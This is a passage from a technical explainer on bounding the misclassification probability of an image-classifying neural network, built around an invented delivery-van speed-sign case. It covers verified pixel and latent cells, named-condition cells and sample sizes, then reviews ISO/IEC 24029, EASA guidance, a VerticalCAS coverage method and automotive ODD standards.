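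This case, including its results, is invented. A delivery company wants to use a network that reads speed-limit signs from a camera on its vans. Its safety team requires a pmi below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The company has a large log of images, each from a separate approach to a sign.

#### Pixel balls

The assessor picks 2,000 images at random from the log, and a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout an L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 around each one. The assessor then checks 3,000 later images and finds none inside any ball. This shows, with 95% confidence, that the balls hold less than 0.1% of the operational profile. If the balls are used as cells, the rest of the profile is uncovered, so the worst-case bound on pmi is close to 1.

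The balls provide more evidence when treated as a random sample. If more than 0.15% of operational images had an error somewhere in their ball, a sample of 2,000 would contain at least one such image more than 95% of the time. Every image lies in its own ball, so the same result limits pmi to 0.15%, which just misses the requirement. The assessor could have reached this limit without a verifier by checking the network's answers on the 2,000 unaltered images. The proofs also show that these answers stay the same under any change of up to two brightness steps per pixel value, including a deliberate one.

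All of this assumes that the assessor tried exactly 2,000 images. If the verifier succeeded on 2,000 out of 2,600, the other 23% of the balls may contain errors, and leaving them out would hide that.

#### Latent cells

The assessor trains a generative model with four latent numbers and divides the range of each into ten intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. At ten seconds per cell, the verifier finishes in 28 hours. The cells it can prove contain 95% of 10,000 fresh images from the log.

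The other 5% is uncovered, so the worst-case bound on pmi is at least 5%, fifty times the limit. The 5% is itself an estimate, and at 95% confidence the true figure could be as high as about 5.4%.

The assessor can lower this bound by labelling the 500 images outside the verified cells. If the network is right on all of them, the assessor can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.6% of such images. Images outside the cells then add at most 5.4% of 0.6%, or about 0.03%, to pmi. The two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. The assessor still needs evidence that proofs about decoded images also hold for the photographs in the verified cells.

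#### Cells for lighting, distance and angle

The assessor now sorts the log by five kinds of lighting, six distance bands and four viewing-angle bands. The last distance and angle bands have no upper limit, and the lighting categories cover the whole day and night, so each image belongs to one of 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 cells.

If the network's failure rate in a cell is λ, the chance that it gets n independent images all right is (1 − λ)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on λ at 95% confidence:

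λ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the network gets all 300 test images in a cell right, the limit for that cell is 0.99%. Testing all 120 cells this way takes 36,000 images. If the assessor instead draws 36,000 images from the operational profile and the network gets them all right, the limit on pmi is 0.0083%, about 120 times lower.

If every cell passes, the limit of about 1% holds for any mixture of the 120 cells, as long as the images within each cell stay similar. The limit of 0.0083% holds only for the mixture in the log.

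Knowing the cell probabilities lets the assessor get more out of the equal-sized samples. The chance that all 36,000 images pass is at most

e^(−300 · (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_120))

This falls below 5% once the failure rates add up to more than about 1%. In the worst case, the most common cell accounts for the whole 1%, so pmi is at most 1% of that cell's probability. If the most common cell holds 8% of the profile, the limit is 0.08%, which meets the requirement. If all the cells were equally likely, the limit would be 0.0083%, the same as for the pooled sample.

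### What the cells add to the pooled figure

Suppose that one cell, distant signs at a steep angle on unlit roads, holds 0.01% of the profile. A random sample of 36,000 images contains about four images from it. Even if the network classifies all four correctly, its failure rate in that cell could be as high as 53%. If the company then opens a rural route where the cell holds 5% of the images, the cell could add up to 2.6 percentage points to pmi. If the company had tested 300 images from the cell without a failure, the cell could add at most 0.05 percentage points.

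The cells also show where failures occur. If most failures come from unlit roads, the company can ask drivers to confirm the speed limit there. With only a pooled failure count, it would not know where to ask.

An assessor can get both benefits by drawing 36,000 images from the profile and then adding images to each cell that has fewer than 300. The extra images belong in the results for their cells but not in the pooled figure.

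For a limit of 1%, the assessor needs 299 images if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is allowed and 628 if two are. The assessor has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing. An assessor who sees one failure in 300 images and then keeps sampling until the total looks good enough gives the network extra chances to pass, so the true confidence is below 95%.

Testing many cells can also produce false reassurance. If all 120 cells had a true failure rate of 1%, about six of them would still pass 300 tests by luck. This matters if some cells fail and the assessor still vouches for the rest. If the assessor instead accepts the network only when every cell passes, a network with any cell above 1% would be accepted less than 5% of the time. To vouch for cells individually, the assessor needs 775 failure-free images from each one for all 120 limits of 1% to hold together at 95% confidence.

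### What a safety argument has to state

A safety argument consists of the reasons a system is safe enough for a particular use and the evidence for them. An argument that relies on a cell-based reliability estimate has to include five things.

1. The set. Give a rule that lets another person decide whether a new image belongs to a cell without knowing the network's answer. For "dusk", this could be a range of sun angles.
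2. The distance. State the measure, the radius and the scale of the pixel values, and whether the assessor measured the distance before or after cropping and resizing. For latent cells, include the exact version of the encoder. Named conditions have no distance, so report how often two people put the same image in the same cell.
3. The source of the images. Say which ones came from a camera in use, a simulator, a decoder or an editing program, and whether the developers used any of them in training.
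4. Evidence of coverage. Give the uncovered probability with its upper confidence limit, and list the cells that have too few images.
5. Triggers for redrawing the cells. Name the measurements that the operator will monitor and the values at which the argument no longer applies.

In the invented case, a claim based on the named conditions might read: "At 95% confidence, the network misreads fewer than 1% of speed-limit signs in each of 120 combinations of lighting, distance and angle. The evidence is 300 photographs per combination, each from a separate approach to a sign, taken with the production camera and kept out of training."

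The trigger for reviewing the cells should be a number. In the latent version of the case, 5% of images fall outside the verified cells, so a month with 2,000 images should produce about 100 of them. Chance alone would rarely produce 130, so the company could review the cells whenever the monthly count reaches 130.

The parts of the assessment that need redoing depend on what changed. If the network is retrained, the assessor can keep the partition and its probabilities but has to measure the failure rates again. A new route changes the probabilities, but the failure rates can stay if the images within each cell still resemble the earlier ones. A new camera or lens changes pixel distances and latent points, so the assessor has to recheck pixel and latent cells, and needs new photographs to measure the failure rates for named conditions. A new sign design may change the correct answers.

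### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer can find many weak partitions without repeating the calculations.

| Warning sign | Possible problem | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| A pass rate without the number of attempts | The team left out timeouts or failed proofs | A result for every image selected at the start |
| Coverage given as a share of cells | The checked cells may hold very little probability | The share of recent operational images in checked cells |
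| Estimated pmi far below the test error | The network's own answers served as labels, or the weights count the profile twice | Both figures for the same fresh images |
| A total that changes with the cell size | The method adds more noise as the cells grow, or mislabels large cells | Results for several cell sizes |
| Tests only on decoded or edited images | The generator causes failures or hides them | Results on matching photographs |
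| Cells that depend on the correct answer or the network's output | Nobody can sort new images before the network runs | A trial in which another person sorts unlabelled images |
| A radius, threshold or boundary that changed during testing | The team fitted the test to the network | The dated test plan, and fresh images for the final cells |

Engineers sometimes change the radius in good faith. In the Confiance.ai procedure, if the network narrowly misses its target, they can weaken the disturbance until the network passes. This is a reasonable way to find out how much disturbance the network tolerates, but it doesn't show that the network meets the original requirement. The reviewer should compare the final strength with the disturbances measured in use.

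### International standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It requires clearly defined attributes for the domain, which is the set of possible inputs. One example describes a domain of face images by conditions such as a face at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of it visible.

A proof that the network's output stays the same must state at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. The proof must cover the whole domain, not only a set of examples. The assessor also needs to know the expected output in advance, which matches the requirement that each cell have one correct answer.

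The standard warns that a guarantee around one test image doesn't extend to other test images, so an assessor who follows it can't present 2,000 verified balls as a guarantee for the whole road network. Properties that hold over all possible inputs are easier to specify when each input variable has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, but a single pixel value has no such meaning.

ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC lists it as a Draft International Standard on which voting has closed, and the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* dates that stage to 28 April 2026. The requirements may still change before publication.

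The draft of ISO/IEC (2025) requires an organisation to document the intended domain and set thresholds before the assessment. An assessor may divide the data into regions but has to justify the choice, so that the division doesn't skew the result. The network must meet the threshold in each part of the domain, so a good pooled figure would not be enough for the sign network. The assessor also has to test disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations.

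During operation, the organisation has to collect representative data regularly and test the network against the same thresholds. The draft also treats a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness concern, such as when a speech system is designed for equal numbers of men and women but its users turn out to be 80% men.

The draft acknowledges that statistical methods are not sound, and adds that they can explore the entire input space. That claim is too strong for images. A sample of 36,000 photographs can bound the failure rate on the distribution it was drawn from, but it contains almost none of the possible images.

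### European aviation guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, bases its guidance on operating conditions. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) describes these conditions at two levels. The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole system should work. The operational design domain, or ODD, refines them for the part that contains the neural network. It can add factors such as camera blur and set stricter limits on the weather. The permitted range of one factor can also depend on the value of another.

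EASA suggests checking whether a data set is complete by dividing the operating parameters into intervals and counting the data points in each resulting box. The 120 cells of the sign case are such boxes. The test data should cover the whole ODD and be representative of it. These aims conflict, since completeness requires images from rare cells and representativeness requires the proportions found in use. Both can be served by drawing a sample from the profile and then adding images to the rare cells.

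Under the guidance, applicants should also evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. If this means every pair of intervals, the sign case has 74 pairs, and 30 well-chosen images can cover them all. Those 30 images would leave 90 of the 120 cells empty, so an applicant who reports pair coverage still needs a much larger sample to support a numerical claim.

EASA recognises that named factors can't fully describe images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests adding methods that work on the images themselves, such as a function that estimates whether a data set comes from the intended distribution. It calls formal methods promising for checking robustness in adverse conditions, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. For now, EASA plans to accept only applications that don't use machine learning in software or hardware with the highest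 assurance levels.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA is also developing formal rules. It has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

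### Coverage in an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The concept paper leaves open how an applicant should show that coverage is complete. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and try it on VerticalCAS, which tells pilots how to change their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are physical quantities, so the cells can be defined without images.

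1. They divide the relative altitude into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. With nine possible previous instructions, this makes 55,296,000 combinations.
2. They merge the nine previous instructions into one value and treat the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed, which leaves 192,000 combinations.
3. They remove combinations in which the aircraft can't come dangerously close in the time left. If the vertical gap can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute and a gap of 100 feet is dangerous, the largest relevant gap with t minutes left is 100 + 3,200 · t feet, up to the system's limit of 1,500. With ten seconds left, this is 633 feet.
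4. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations.
5. They count a combination as covered if at least one recorded data point falls in it, and list the rest as new scenarios to test.

Stefani and colleagues' existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The same data had covered 6,455 combinations before steps 3 and 4, so those steps removed as irrelevant more than two thirds of the combinations that earlier tests had reached. The researchers expected low coverage because nobody had designed those tests to cover the ODD.

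Stefani and colleagues argue that none of the combinations they removed is relevant to safety. The limit on the vertical gap has a clear physical basis as long as the other aircraft flies level. Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart is harder to defend, because a wrong instruction could turn them back towards each other. Because they also merged the previous instructions, one test can stand for nine situations in which the system may respond differently.

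The 2.62% is a share of combinations, so it doesn't give the uncovered probability. The covered combinations could account for most of the traffic or hardly any of it. Stefani and colleagues also stress that testing a combination is enough to cover it, but doesn't show that the system behaves correctly there. One data point per cell is useful for finding gaps, but bounding the failure rate at 1% would take about 300 independent, failure-free data points. Stefani and colleagues add that covering the operating parameters doesn't guarantee even coverage of a network's internal representation, and they regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary.

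### Road vehicles

Automotive standards also describe intended use through operating conditions. ISO 34503, published in 2023, sets out how to specify the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system. It groups the conditions into scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). An assessor can use these groups as a first list of factors for named cells.

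ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Named cells organise the known scenarios. To find unknown ones, an assessor has to look at the images labelled "other" and at unexplained failures in cells that seemed safe.
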